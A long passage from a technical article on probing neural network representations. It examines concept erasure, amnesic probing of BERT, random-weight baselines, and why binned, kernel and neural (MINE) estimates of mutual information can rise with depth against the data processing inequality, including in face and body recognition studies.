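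The guarantee also doesn't cover every way of scoring a linear probe. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can still reach 75% on the two-bit input. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

Some newer methods are designed to hide attributes from nonlinear probes as well. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this on short biographies by erasing gender while trying to keep the person's profession readable. Three kinds of nonlinear probe identified gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy for profession stayed above 73%. In another test, a nearest-neighbour probe still reached 57.3% against a baseline of 50.1%. These results suggest that the probes tested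 cannot easily recover the erased attribute, but they cannot establish that mutual information is zero.

Stronger erasure can also discard more of the representation. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the attribute became steadily harder to recover as the method preserved fewer dimensions. Part of the fall in predictability may come from a real loss of information, so such an experiment no longer isolates the effect of form.

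#### From readable to used

Erasure can also test whether a network uses an attribute, which a probe score cannot show. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a property of a word from BERT's final representation, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until linear classifiers did hardly better than guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

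BERT identified about 94% of words correctly before any editing. This figure is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
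| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries much better than chance, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

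The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is much stronger than the evidence that it uses grammatical relations. Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which leaves little information of any kind, and removing random directions was nearly as damaging. The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%.

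These edits came just before word prediction, so BERT may still use phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. After an edit lower in the network, later nonlinear layers can make the erased attribute linearly readable again. If a linear probe finds the attribute after such an edit to a full layer state, the data processing inequality implies that the edited state still had information about it. *LEACE* addresses this with "concept scrubbing", which applies the erasure at every layer in turn.

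Successful linear erasure is weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on an attribute. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, warns that a visual cue can keep influencing a decision after linear probes can no longer detect it. The cue's effects may survive in nonlinear form or in other units, or later computation may already have incorporated them.

### Networks with random weights

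In an untrained network, any improvement in a probe's score between layers must come from the architecture and random weights. In the untrained digit network that Alain and Bengio probed, probe error on new images fell from 8% to 2% across the layers.

The two-bit example shows how random layers can help. Suppose the next layer passes on both input bits, so that it loses nothing, and adds one ReLU unit with randomly chosen weights of 2 and −1:

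$$u = \text{relu}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

The attribute, whether the bits differ, now equals $x_2 - 3x_1 + 2u$, so a linear probe can read it perfectly. Any two nonzero weights of opposite sign would work. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, a random unit has a 50% chance of being useful, and a layer of ten such units has a 99.9% chance of including at least one. The untrained layer raises linear V-information from 0 to 1 bit by adding nonlinear combinations of the input.

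Random units are much less useful for complicated attributes. With carefully chosen weights, 20 ReLU units could make it linearly readable whether 20 bits contain an odd number of ones. Random weights would almost never have suitable values, so a linear probe on a random layer of ordinary width would perform close to chance.

Results on harder tasks are similar. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) cites accuracies of 53.2% and 74.8% for random networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, though it suggests that the earlier researchers trained more than the final layer. For the sentiment of film reviews, *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a peak of 80.7% for linear probes on a random recurrent network. In the paper's own tests on a different dataset,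 random networks averaged 57.8% and peaked at 76%. Because a single random network may be unusually good or bad, a researcher needs the average over many as a baseline.

Simple visual attributes can survive random layers particularly well. *Online Object Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2019) froze the lower part of an image network at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above. Nearest-neighbour comparison then misidentified an object's colour 5.6% of the time and its category 43.0% of the time, compared with about 88% and 92% for guessing. The trained layers account for some of this accuracy, but they could use only the information that the random layers preserved.

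Training can even make an attribute harder to read. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) trained networks on partly mislabeled data. When 80% of the labels were corrupted, one type of probe predicted the correct categories better before training, when the weights were random, than after training in several of the networks, including one for handwritten digits.

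The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues holds both before and after training, which makes the comparison with random weights especially useful for language models. At the last position, after any block, trained and untrained models have exactly the same mutual information with every attribute of the prompt. Apart from the effects of rounding, any difference between their probe scores therefore comes from the form of the information. A researcher can estimate what training contributed by subtracting the untrained model's score, which may be well above chance. An untrained network has not learned to use any attribute for a task, so its score also shows that a probe's ability to read an attribute is weak evidence that the network uses it.

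## How estimates of mutual information break the ordering of layers

Some published curves that rise with depth plot estimates of mutual information rather than a probe's accuracy. For full layer states, the data processing inequality rules out such a rise in the true values. But the estimates are computed from samples, and they are guaranteed to follow the inequality's ordering only if they are close to the true value at every layer.

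### Infinite and finite targets

Researchers estimate a layer's mutual information with an attribute, $I(A;L)$, and with the whole input, $I(X;L)$. The second is a poor target for estimation because it can be infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018) proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that it is infinite for almost every choice of weights if the input varies continuously and the activation function is tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU (a ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero). A deterministic network adds no noise, so a layer's mutual information with the input equals the layer's own entropy, which is infinite if the layer's values vary continuously. With an ordinary ReLU, the mutual information can be finite because the ReLU may turn whole ranges of inputs into zero and leave only a few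 distinct outputs.

If we instead treat a dataset of $N$ different inputs as the whole population, $I(X;L)$ equals $\log N$ at every layer that keeps the inputs distinct. For 1,024 photographs, that is 10 bits. In both cases the true mutual information doesn't change with depth, so any change in the estimates comes from the estimator.

An attribute with a fixed number of values is a better target, because $I(A;L)$ cannot exceed the attribute's entropy. But if photographs perfectly determined yaw as an exact angle, its mutual information with them would be infinite, as would its mutual information with any layer that still determined it. A finite estimate for exact yaw therefore reflects some mixture of real ambiguity in the photographs and limits of the estimator.

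### Counting in bins

The oldest approach divides the range of each unit's activations into bins and counts how often each attribute value occurs in each combination of bins, or cell. If $\hat{p}$ stands for a share of the dataset and $b$ for a cell, the estimate is

$$\hat{I}(A;L) = \sum_{a,b} \hat{p}(a,b)\log\frac{\hat{p}(a,b)}{\hat{p}(a)\,\hat{p}(b)}$$

Binning is a form of rounding, so one binned layer need not determine the next, and the data processing inequality does not apply to the binned layers. In an example from Amjad and Geiger, inputs fall into four equally common groups, two from each class, and two different networks each produce a single number that determines the class. Each output is split into two bins at 0.5. One network puts the two classes on opposite sides of the threshold, so its binned output has 1 bit of mutual information with the class. The other puts one group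 from each class on each side, so its binned output has none. If the second output belonged to an early layer and the first to a later layer of the same network, the binned estimate would rise from 0 to 1 bit while the true mutual information stayed at 1 bit.

Finer bins would separate the groups in this example, but they inflate the estimate when the cells greatly outnumber the data points. Suppose each of 1,000 photographs falls into its own cell. Knowing the cell then identifies the photograph and its label, so the estimate equals the full entropy of the labels, even if the labels came from coin tosses.

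The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins per unit, which gives 900 cells for a layer of two units and about $5 \times 10^{17}$ for a layer of twelve. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on a layer's width. Geiger describes a network whose six hidden layers had 12, 3, 2, 12, 2 and 2 units. Throughout training, the binned estimate of $I(X;L)$ was higher for the fourth layer than for the third, although the fourth layer gets all its information from the third. He attributes this to the third layer having only two units, and so fewer cells for the data to spread over. With 30 bins per unit, the estimate for a two-unit layer cannot exceed 9.8 bits, while distinguishing all 4,096 input patterns that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used takes 12 bits.

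Layer width can also produce an ordering that looks correct. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, the layers narrowed from 10 units to 3, and the estimates of $I(X;L)$ fell with depth. Geiger points out that the narrowing may explain the fall. Estimates that fall with depth are therefore weak evidence that an estimator satisfies the data processing inequality.

The estimate also depends on the scale of the activations. Making every activation ten times larger has the same effect on the estimate as making fixed bins ten times narrower. If the bins are 0.5 wide and a layer's activations all lie between 0 and 0.4, the estimate is zero no matter what information the layer contains.

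Geiger still expects binned estimates of $I(A;L)$ to follow the theorem's ordering approximately if the bins suit the data and the dataset is large enough. But layers with thousands of units would need an impossibly large dataset to fill their cells.

### Adding noise

Kernel density estimation replaces each data point with a small bell-shaped curve, which amounts to adding normally distributed noise $\varepsilon$ to the layer and estimating $I(A;L+\varepsilon)$. The noise keeps the estimate finite, even for $I(X;L)$. But the network itself computes its second layer from the first layer without the noise, so the noisy second layer can have more mutual information with the attribute than the noisy first layer.

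A network that only doubles a number shows this. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no attribute with equally common values as a single activation, −0.5 for no and 0.5 for yes, and the next two layers each multiply it by two. If the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the results are as follows:

| Layer | Activation for no and yes | True mutual information | Mutual information after adding noise |
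|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.16 bit |
| 2 | −1 and 1 | 1 bit | 0.49 bit |
| 3 | −2 and 2 | 1 bit | 0.91 bit |

The estimate rises only because the two activations are farther apart relative to the noise. Geiger argues that most estimators applied to networks likewise depend on geometry, that is, on how widely a layer spreads its data points and how tightly it clusters them.

We can sometimes catch such errors with Fano's inequality, because a network's accuracy sets a minimum for the information about the label in each layer. Geiger discusses a study of three networks that recognized handwritten digits with over 95% accuracy. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least 2.9 bits about the digit in every layer. The kernel estimates for the three networks' final layers levelled off at about 1, 2 and 3 bits, so at least two were far too low. Geiger suspects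 that the researchers added too much noise.

The order does hold in some experiments. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (2018) estimates entropy from a matrix of similarities between data points, and reports that the results validated two data processing inequalities. But estimates of this kind also need a kernel width. Geiger notes that one common rule for choosing it gives results that depend on the number of units and change under linear transformations, whereas true mutual information stays the same under any invertible linear transformation.

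### Training a critic

Neural estimators avoid bins and kernels by turning estimation into an optimization problem. Belghazi and colleagues introduced the best-known one, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator or MINE, in 2018, and the expressivity scores of Dhar and colleagues are neural estimates too. MINE relies on the Donsker-Varadhan bound:

$$I(A;L) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(a,l)}\left[T(a,l)\right] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(l)}\left[e^{T(a,l)}\right]$$

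Here $T$ is a function, called the critic, that gives a score to any pair of an attribute value and a representation. The first average is over matched pairs, in which both come from the same input. The other is over mismatched pairs, in which the attribute value and the representation come from independently chosen inputs. The right-hand side is large when the critic scores matched pairs high and mismatched pairs low. It equals the mutual information when

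$$T(a,l) = \log\frac{p(a,l)}{p(a)\,p(l)}$$

This ideal critic is unknown for a real layer, so researchers train a separate neural network to approximate it. They run a batch of inputs through the frozen network, pair each representation with its own attribute value, and make mismatched pairs, for instance by shuffling the attribute values. The critic scores all the pairs, and gradient ascent adjusts the critic's weights to increase the right-hand side. The logarithm of an average from a small batch gives biased gradients, so MINE keeps a running average of the exponential term over many batches. The final value of the right-hand side is the estimate.

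A critic does much the same job as a probe. Take any probe $q$ and turn it into a critic by setting

$$T(a,l) = \log\frac{q(a \mid l)}{p(a)}$$

For mismatched pairs, the average of $e^T$ is then exactly 1, because the probe's probabilities for each representation add up to 1. Its logarithm is zero and the second term disappears. The first term is $H(A)$ minus the probe's expected log loss, which is the probe's score. For a critic $T$ of any form, the bound falls short of the true mutual information by

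$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(a,l)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(a)\,p(l)\,e^{T(a,l)}}{Z}\right)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This shortfall plays the same role as the probe gap, and it can shrink with depth for the same reason.

Suppose that, in the two-bit toy network, the critic's score for each attribute value is a linear function of the representation. At the input, the average representation is the same whether or not the bits differ, so the critic has the same average score on matched and mismatched pairs. The logarithm of the average exponentiated score is never below the average score, so the bound cannot exceed zero. After the two ReLU units, a linear critic can give every matched pair a score of $d$ and every pair with the wrong attribute value a score of $-d$. As $d$ grows, the bound approaches 1 bit. An estimate labelled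 "mutual information" would therefore rise from 0 to 1 bit, as linear V-information does.

The critics used in practice are small neural networks rather than linear functions. They can handle two bits, but they generally cannot reproduce dozens of layers of another network. Their estimates therefore depend both on how much information a layer contains about the attribute and on how hard the attribute is to extract.

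Estimates from separate critics can contradict one another even at a single layer. *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* used MINE to estimate the mutual information of layers in VGG-16, an image classifier, with the input and the label. A layer that takes its information from the input cannot have more mutual information with the label than with the input. Yet Geiger observes that at the end of training, the estimates for layers 13 to 16 were higher for the label than for the input.

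### Limits that apply to any critic

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) traces further problems, caused by finite samples, to the exponential term. Suppose a critic scores every matched pair in a sample $F$ and every mismatched pair 0. The estimate is then $F$, and the sample puts no limit on how large $F$ can be. But a type of mismatched pair that occurs once in $N$ draws may also score $F$, and a sample of $N$ has at least a 25% chance of missing it. Including it would add about $e^F/N$ to the average in that term and, when $F$ is large, reduce the estimate to roughly $\ln N$. A cautious researcher therefore could not certify more than $\ln N$ from such a sample.

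They went on to prove a limit for every possible method. Consider any procedure that takes $N$ samples and returns a number that, for every distribution, has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding the true mutual information. If $N$ is at least 50, then with at least 96% probability the number it returns is no higher than

$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

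This theorem is a serious obstacle to measuring $I(X;L)$, which can be hundreds of bits, but it has little to do with rising curves for attributes. With 1,000 samples the limit is about 18.8 nats, or 27 bits, while a yes-or-no attribute has at most 1 bit and yaw divided into eight ranges has at most 3. The theorem therefore allows a good estimate for either attribute, although it doesn't guarantee one.

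Much the same is true of a result about variance by Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*. They showed that even with the ideal critic, when the number $n$ of mismatched pairs is large, the variance of MINE's estimate is at least about

$$\frac{e^{I}-1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true mutual information in nats. With 10,000 mismatched pairs, this means a standard deviation of at least 0.01 nat if the true value is 1 bit, and 0.32 nat if it is 10 bits. The first is small enough to compare layers, and the second could hide or invent a modest rise. A critic that differs from the ideal can have lower variance, but at the price of a larger shortfall. For attributes with few values, the shortfall of the critic is therefore a more likely source of a large false rise than the variance that this formula describes.

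Song and Ermon also proposed three tests that any estimator of mutual information should pass:

- **Independence.** The estimate is zero for independent variables.
- **Data processing.** Applying functions to the variables does not increase the estimate, and attaching processed copies to the originals leaves it about the same.
- **Additivity.** Two independent copies of a pair of variables give about twice the estimate for one.

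None of the estimators examined passed all three tests on images. Those that model the probability distributions themselves did badly on independence and data processing when mutual information was low. Those that train a critic, such as MINE, failed additivity when mutual information was high.

Later results are mixed. *DEMI* (2020) ran the tests on handwritten digits, comparing each image with a copy in which some rows were hidden. Most estimators performed well as more rows became visible, and attaching a redundant copy barely changed their results. The exception was a version of SMILE, Song and Ermon's estimator, without the clipping that normally limits its variance. *MIST* (2025) trained an estimator on examples with known mutual information and found that it roughly passed the independence test but was inconsistent on the other two.

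Hiding rows of a picture is milder processing than what a network layer does, so an estimator can pass these tests and still give a wrong estimate for an early layer, where the relevant information may take a complicated form.

### A benchmark with known answers

Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, constructed pairs of realistic images whose true mutual information is known. Each pair contains two different pictures of the same handwritten digit, either 0 or 1. The pictures share only the digit, which can be read from either one, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Combining four independent digits into one larger picture gives 4 bits. To get values between whole numbers, they made the digit in the second picture differ from the first at a chosen rate, as in Shannon's noisy channel.

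On the images themselves, several estimators did well. At a true value of 1 bit, MINE returned 0.996 for images of 100 pixels and 0.997 after Lee and Rhee enlarged them to 10,000, so adding pixels did not in itself hurt the estimate. Some variance problems were also milder than in tests on artificial data. At 10 bits, a direct estimate from the Donsker-Varadhan bound had a mean squared error of about 10 million on normally distributed data, but only 9.5 on images and 2.3 on text.

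When the true value was 2 bits, the bias on images stayed at about 0.3 as the critic grew from one layer to five. Critic size could still matter for an attribute that takes many steps of computation to extract, which would be a harder test than reading a digit in a clean picture.

Lee and Rhee then passed both pictures in each pair through ResNet-50, a standard residual network they had trained on the digits, and estimated the mutual information between the two representations at each depth. The data processing inequality implies that this quantity cannot rise with depth, but the estimates rose in steps where the network changes the size of its output. Only the estimates for the upper layers were close to the true value for the pictures. These layers must have retained nearly all of the shared information, so the lower layers must have had it too. The true curve was therefore nearly flat,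 and the steps were almost entirely estimation error.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that an estimator can produce a rising curve when the information is constant. However, it does not measure the size of the error for an attribute curve, because both of its variables were representations. In an estimate of $I(A;L)$, one variable is the attribute's exact value, which should make the critic's task easier.

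The cause of the steps is also unclear. Lee and Rhee suggest that lower layers may be noisier and have features that are less distinctive. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They placed the digits on unrelated background photographs, which left the true mutual information unchanged. At a true value of 2 bits, every estimator became much less accurate once the background exceeded 40% of its full strength. A network that gradually removes irrelevant detail could therefore raise the estimate without adding information. But the digits in the ResNet-50 experiment had no backgrounds, so any irrelevant detail must have come from the handwriting or from the network's own features.

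### Label information in VGG and ResNet

Studies of larger image classifiers report the same pattern, but the true mutual information is unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against it. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability Through Conductance-Based Information Plane Analysis* (2024) estimated mutual information with the label in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs. The estimates were very low in the first three layers and highest at layers 7, 8 and 10 of VGG-16 and layers 14 to 16 of ResNet-50. The paper comments that the decrease expected in theory does not always occur in practice. But if the measurements covered full layer states, the data processing inequality allows no exceptions, and the rise must be an estimation error.

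*Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that mutual information with the label "grows reliably with depth" in VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, although it describes the curves in detail only for the first two. The paper uses Imagenette2, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and describes the early layers of the trained networks as weakly informative about the label.

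That cannot be true of the full layer states. One of their VGG-16 networks classified 79.4% of validation images correctly. For ten equally common classes, Fano's inequality then implies that every layer contains at least 1.9 of the possible 3.3 bits of information about the label.

Their estimator explains the discrepancy. It averaged each channel over all positions in the image, sorted the averages into bins, with a setting of 20, and counted. If a channel is active on the left for one class and on the right for another, its average is the same for both. A later channel that responds only to activity on the left would have different averages for the two classes. As with the channel averages in i-RevNet, the mutual information between the averages and the label can therefore rise with depth, even if the estimator makes no further errors.

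The main text does not explain how the averages from dozens or hundreds of channels become one value for a layer. Binning them all jointly would create far more cells than images, so even the early layers would score close to the full label entropy, which they did not. If the layer's value is instead an average over separate channels, it can rise because more channels hold the same information. For example, if one channel in 100 has 1 bit about an attribute and the rest have none, the average is 0.01 bit. If the next layer copies that channel into 50 of its 100 channels, the average rises to 0.5 bit, but the layer still has only 1 bit in total.

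Issitt and colleagues say that they compare only relative values, and that using the same estimator and settings everywhere makes the comparison consistent. That would be true if the error were similar at every layer, but their measurements between pairs of VGG-16 layers suggest that it isn't. If we treat the dataset as the population and every layer keeps the images distinct, all pairs of layers have the same true mutual information, $\log N$. Yet their estimate for the first two convolutional layers was roughly a hundred times the estimate for any other pair.

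The rising curves still reflect an effect of training. With random weights, the same architectures and estimator gave uniformly low values for the label at every depth, so neither the architecture nor the binning produces the rise alone. Training evidently makes the label easier to read from the average activity of individual channels. The channels that scored highest also mattered for classification. When Issitt and colleagues removed the six to eight VGG-16 channels with the most information about a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 1.5 to 2%, compared with 0.1 to 0.3% for equally many random or low-scoring channels. Larger removals reduced some classes' accuracy by 7 to 19%, compared with 0.5 to 1% for random channels.

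## Face and body recognition networks: the measured curves

The yaw curve central to the puzzle comes from a study by Dhar and colleagues, who described their measurements in enough detail to test the possible explanations. They examined two face recognition networks, a ResNet-101 and an Inception ResNet v2. They ran a separate collection, IJB-C, through both networks, with 31,334 photographs and 117,542 video frames of 3,531 people. Another network, All-in-One, estimated the yaw, age and sex labels from the images.

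At each layer they trained a MINE critic with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, repeated the training 16 times, and averaged the results. (Their definition of expressivity calls for the best critic, so an average understates it, perhaps by more at layers where training is less reliable.) As a check, they also fitted a linear regression to 3,000 images and measured its error in predicting yaw on 2,000 others. The results for the ResNet-101 were:

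| Layer | What the critic and the regression read | Yaw expressivity | Regression error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer in the 7th residual block | 11 of 1,024 channels | 1.36 | 11.42 |
| Convolutional layer in the 9th residual block | 42 of 2,048 channels | 1.48 | 8.64 |
| Final pooling layer | all 2,048 numbers | 1.23 | 11.57 |
| Final fully connected layer | all 512 numbers | 0.59 | 11.65 |

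The higher a layer's expressivity, the lower its regression error. The same relationship held in the final layer during training. Between 25,000 and 200,000 steps, its regression error for yaw rose from 9.40 to 11.65 degrees while expressivity fell from 1.13 to 0.59.

The changes in error and expressivity between layers match less well in size. If prediction errors are normally distributed, cutting the typical error from 11.42 to 8.64 degrees corresponds to a gain of $\ln(11.42/8.64) \approx 0.28$ nat, but expressivity rose by only 0.12. Between the last two layers, the change in error corresponds to less than 0.01 nat, yet expressivity halved.

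Overfitting could explain the second mismatch. With the same 3,000 images, the regression had to fit 2,048 weights at the pooling layer but only 512 at the final layer. If Dhar and colleagues used ordinary least squares and the activations were roughly normal, the earlier formula for the error of a regression with limited data implies that unlimited training data would have given errors of about 6.1, 4.8, 6.5 and 10.6 degrees. By these estimates, yaw is much harder to read at the final layer, as the critic's result suggests. The rise in yaw encoding between the first two layers remains after the correction, because those layers supplied nearly equal numbers of inputs.

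### Testing the 2019 explanation

Dhar and colleagues explained the rise by treating expressivity as a measure of predictability, and their labels support this interpretation in a way they did not mention. All-in-One computed each yaw value from an image, so the image fully determines the label. If we treat the dataset as the population, and nearly every image has its own yaw value, then the input and every full layer state that keeps the images distinct have close to $\ln 148{,}876 \approx 11.9$ nats of mutual information with yaw. The highest estimate in the table is only 1.48, so the critic is mostly measuring how much a small network can extract.

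But the rise does not need this explanation, because the two convolutional readings covered only some of each layer's channels, and the true mutual information between those partial states and yaw could have risen. Which channels were sampled may matter a good deal. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) probed another face recognition network, a ResNet-50, for 40 yes-or-no attributes such as wearing glasses, and concluded that a few units in each layer carry most of the information about an attribute. If 20 channels in each of the two convolutional layers were especially informative about yaw, a random sample of 11 from 1,024 would include at least one of them about 20% of the time, and a sample of 42 from 2,048 about 34% of the time. Yaw was not among the 40 attributes, and information about it may be spread across more units.

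Dhar and colleagues drew one sample of channels per layer and used it for all 16 runs and for the regression. Averaging the runs therefore evens out differences between critics but not the effect of which channels were sampled. Another sample might have reversed a difference of 0.12.

A layer's position inside its residual block matters too. Diniz and Schwartz compressed each layer's complete output, which could exceed 800,000 numbers, to eight numbers before classifying. Their accuracy curves still had a sawtooth shape, generally lowest at the two narrow layers inside each block and highest where the side path rejoins. They suggest that the narrow layers discard some information about the attribute. Since accuracy recovers at the end of the block, the network must have kept that information elsewhere, probably on the side path. The earlier reading by Dhar and colleagues came from the second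 layer of its block, where Diniz and Schwartz tended to find low accuracy, and the later reading came from the third. Part of the rise in yaw may therefore come from the layers' positions within their blocks rather than from depth.

The published data are not enough to separate these causes. The rise is unlikely to be just noise from training the critics, because regression, a different kind of predictor, also did better on the later set of numbers. But this doesn't show whether those numbers had more mutual information with yaw or had it in a simpler form. To find out, a researcher would have to record complete states between residual blocks, where the theorem applies, and check whether the rise still appears. If it did, lost or gained channels could not explain it.

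In the same study, the cause of the rise is clearer for identity, whose expressivity rose rapidly from the pooling layer to the final layer in both networks. Dhar and colleagues recorded both layers completely, and the final layer takes its input only from the pooling layer, so its mutual information with identity cannot be higher. The rise must therefore come from the estimates. The way they represented identity explains it. They gave each person a number, so the critic had to learn an arbitrary match between 3,531 people and 3,531 numbers, which is far easier once the network has grouped each person's images together, as it is trained to do.

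The fall in yaw encoding over the same step is more ambiguous. The theorem allows a loss of information, and training a network to identify people favors ignoring which way they are facing. But the critic may also miss more of the yaw information at the final layer.

### Three body recognition networks

*A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (Pal, Huang and Chellappa, 2025) applied the method to networks that recognize people from whole-body images. A longer version, *AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026), added infrared images.

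Both papers examine three networks called PFD, DC-Former and SemReID. All three are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. The main experiments used 704,999 images of 2,077 people from BRIAR, a collection that includes pictures taken from up to a kilometre away. The critic had hidden layers of 512 and 128 units, and each figure is the average of five runs. The attributes were gender, yaw, pitch (tilt up or down) and body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared.

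The 2025 paper gives these values for PFD, which has 12 layers:

| Layer | Body mass index | Yaw | Pitch | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.615 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.418 |
| 6 | 0.794 | 0.761 | 0.768 | 0.432 |
| 9 | 1.275 | 0.537 | 0.593 | 0.443 |
| 12 | 1.232 | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.428 |

The encoding of body mass index more than doubled between layers 2 and 9 and then fell slightly. Yaw encoding peaked in the middle layers and ended lower than it began. The other two networks had similar curves with lower values. Body mass index encoding rose from 0.359 to 0.683 in DC-Former and from 0.095 to 0.574 in SemReID, while yaw encoding rose and then fell in both.

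Neither paper mentions the data processing inequality. Both make a stronger claim for expressivity than Dhar and colleagues did in 2019. In *AttriBE*, Pal and colleagues say that a probe's accuracy "reflects only *predictability*", whereas their method directly quantifies the statistical dependency between features and attributes. The 2025 paper says that it measures information "regardless of classifier performance". Yet Dhar and colleagues used the word "predictability" to explain what nearly the same measurement shows, and the 2025 paper elsewhere describes expressivity as a measure of how well an attribute can be predicted.

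If the critics had measured mutual information accurately on full layer states, the values for body mass index could not have risen with depth. But a critic, like a probe, is a trained predictor that can miss information. Its advantages over a linear classifier are that it can use nonlinear patterns and handle continuous attributes without sorting them into ranges.

If 1.275 nats is a valid lower bound on the information about body mass index at layer 9 of PFD, the full states of layers 2, 4 and 6 must each contain at least that much. The estimate of 0.515 nats at layer 2 is then at least 0.76 nats too low, because the critic either could not extract the rest or never received it.

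Both are possible. For SemReID, Pal and colleagues describe the final features as a vector for the whole image, joined to the average of three vectors for the face, upper body and lower body. They do not specify which tokens they read at the earlier layers. If they read a token that summarizes the image, later layers could have added information from the patches to that token. The token's mutual information with body mass index would then really have risen, as happened at the second position of the two-word sentences.

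Some of the yaw readings in SemReID are so low that they are weak evidence about the network. Expressivity was 0.0026 at layer 2, 0.0716 at layer 9 and 0.0119 at layer 12. If the layer 9 figure is a valid lower bound, the full state of layer 2 contains more than 25 times as much yaw information as the critic measured there. At the final layer, the reading dropped from 0.25 after the first round of training to 0.00003 after the fifth. Pal and colleagues interpret this as active suppression of yaw. That may be right, but the reading would also be zero if the critic had learned nothing and gave every pair the same score.

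### Attributes that stay fixed for each person

The curves for body mass index and yaw may diverge because a person's body mass index is the same, or nearly the same, in every image in the collection, while yaw changes from one image to the next. A network that learns to identify people maps images of the same person to similar representations. A critic can then learn which body mass index belongs to which person, even if the representation does not encode body shape separately. Recognizing the person does not help the critic with yaw.

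The critics were large enough to do this. A critic that takes the 1,536 numbers of SemReID's final features as input has more than 850,000 weights and would need to associate only 2,077 people with their values. Neither paper describes scoring the critics on people left out of the training data.

Dhar and colleagues recognized the same problem with age. Most of the IJB-C images of each person date from a short period, so age could act as a clue to identity. They gave this as one reason age had the highest expressivity of the three attributes in the final layer, at 1.19 compared with 0.59 for yaw. Diniz and Schwartz found a related pattern with ordinary classifiers, whose accuracy fell with depth for attributes that vary between images of the same person, such as blur and mouth position.

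Separation of identities can explain only part of the rise in expressivity for body mass index, because gender is also fixed for each person and does not show the same rise. Its expressivity in PFD barely changed after layer 4, and in DC-Former it fell from 0.349 in the middle to 0.286 at the end. Gender has two values in these data, so its expressivity cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nat, but the DC-Former values are well below that limit. The networks may also make body shape easier to read because it helps them tell people apart.

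The researchers could distinguish the two by giving each person someone else's body mass index, keeping it the same across all images of that person, and training new critics. Any expressivity that remained would come from recognizing people, since the false values would have no connection with body shape. A more direct check would be to test the original critics on new people, because only critics that had learned to read body shape would succeed.

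### Infrared images and entropy ceilings

In *AttriBE*, Pal and colleagues also tested SemReID on IJB-MDF, a collection of videos of 251 people in visible light and three bands of infrared. They used 31 visible-light videos taken from 500 metres and 42 videos in each infrared band taken from 30 metres. In a version of SemReID trained only on visible-light images, the encoding of body mass index, pitch, yaw and age rose steadily with depth, and the encoding of yaw no longer peaked in the middle layers.

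The curves also rose steadily on the visible-light videos, so infrared cannot be the whole reason. Pal and colleagues point instead to the narrow range of attributes in the collection, where most people are nearly facing the camera and have similar ages and body mass indexes. They suggest that this reduces competition between identity and other attributes, so deeper layers accumulate information about both.

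The size of the estimates casts doubt on this explanation. The estimates for body mass index and pitch levelled off at about 2 to 2.5 on IJB-MDF, but were only 0.57 and 0.27 at SemReID's final layer on BRIAR. Other things being equal, a narrower range of attribute values should lower mutual information because there is less to learn, and errors in the labels should lower it further. The pose labels were estimated by another program, and up to 12.1% of the frames in one infrared band had ambiguous identities.

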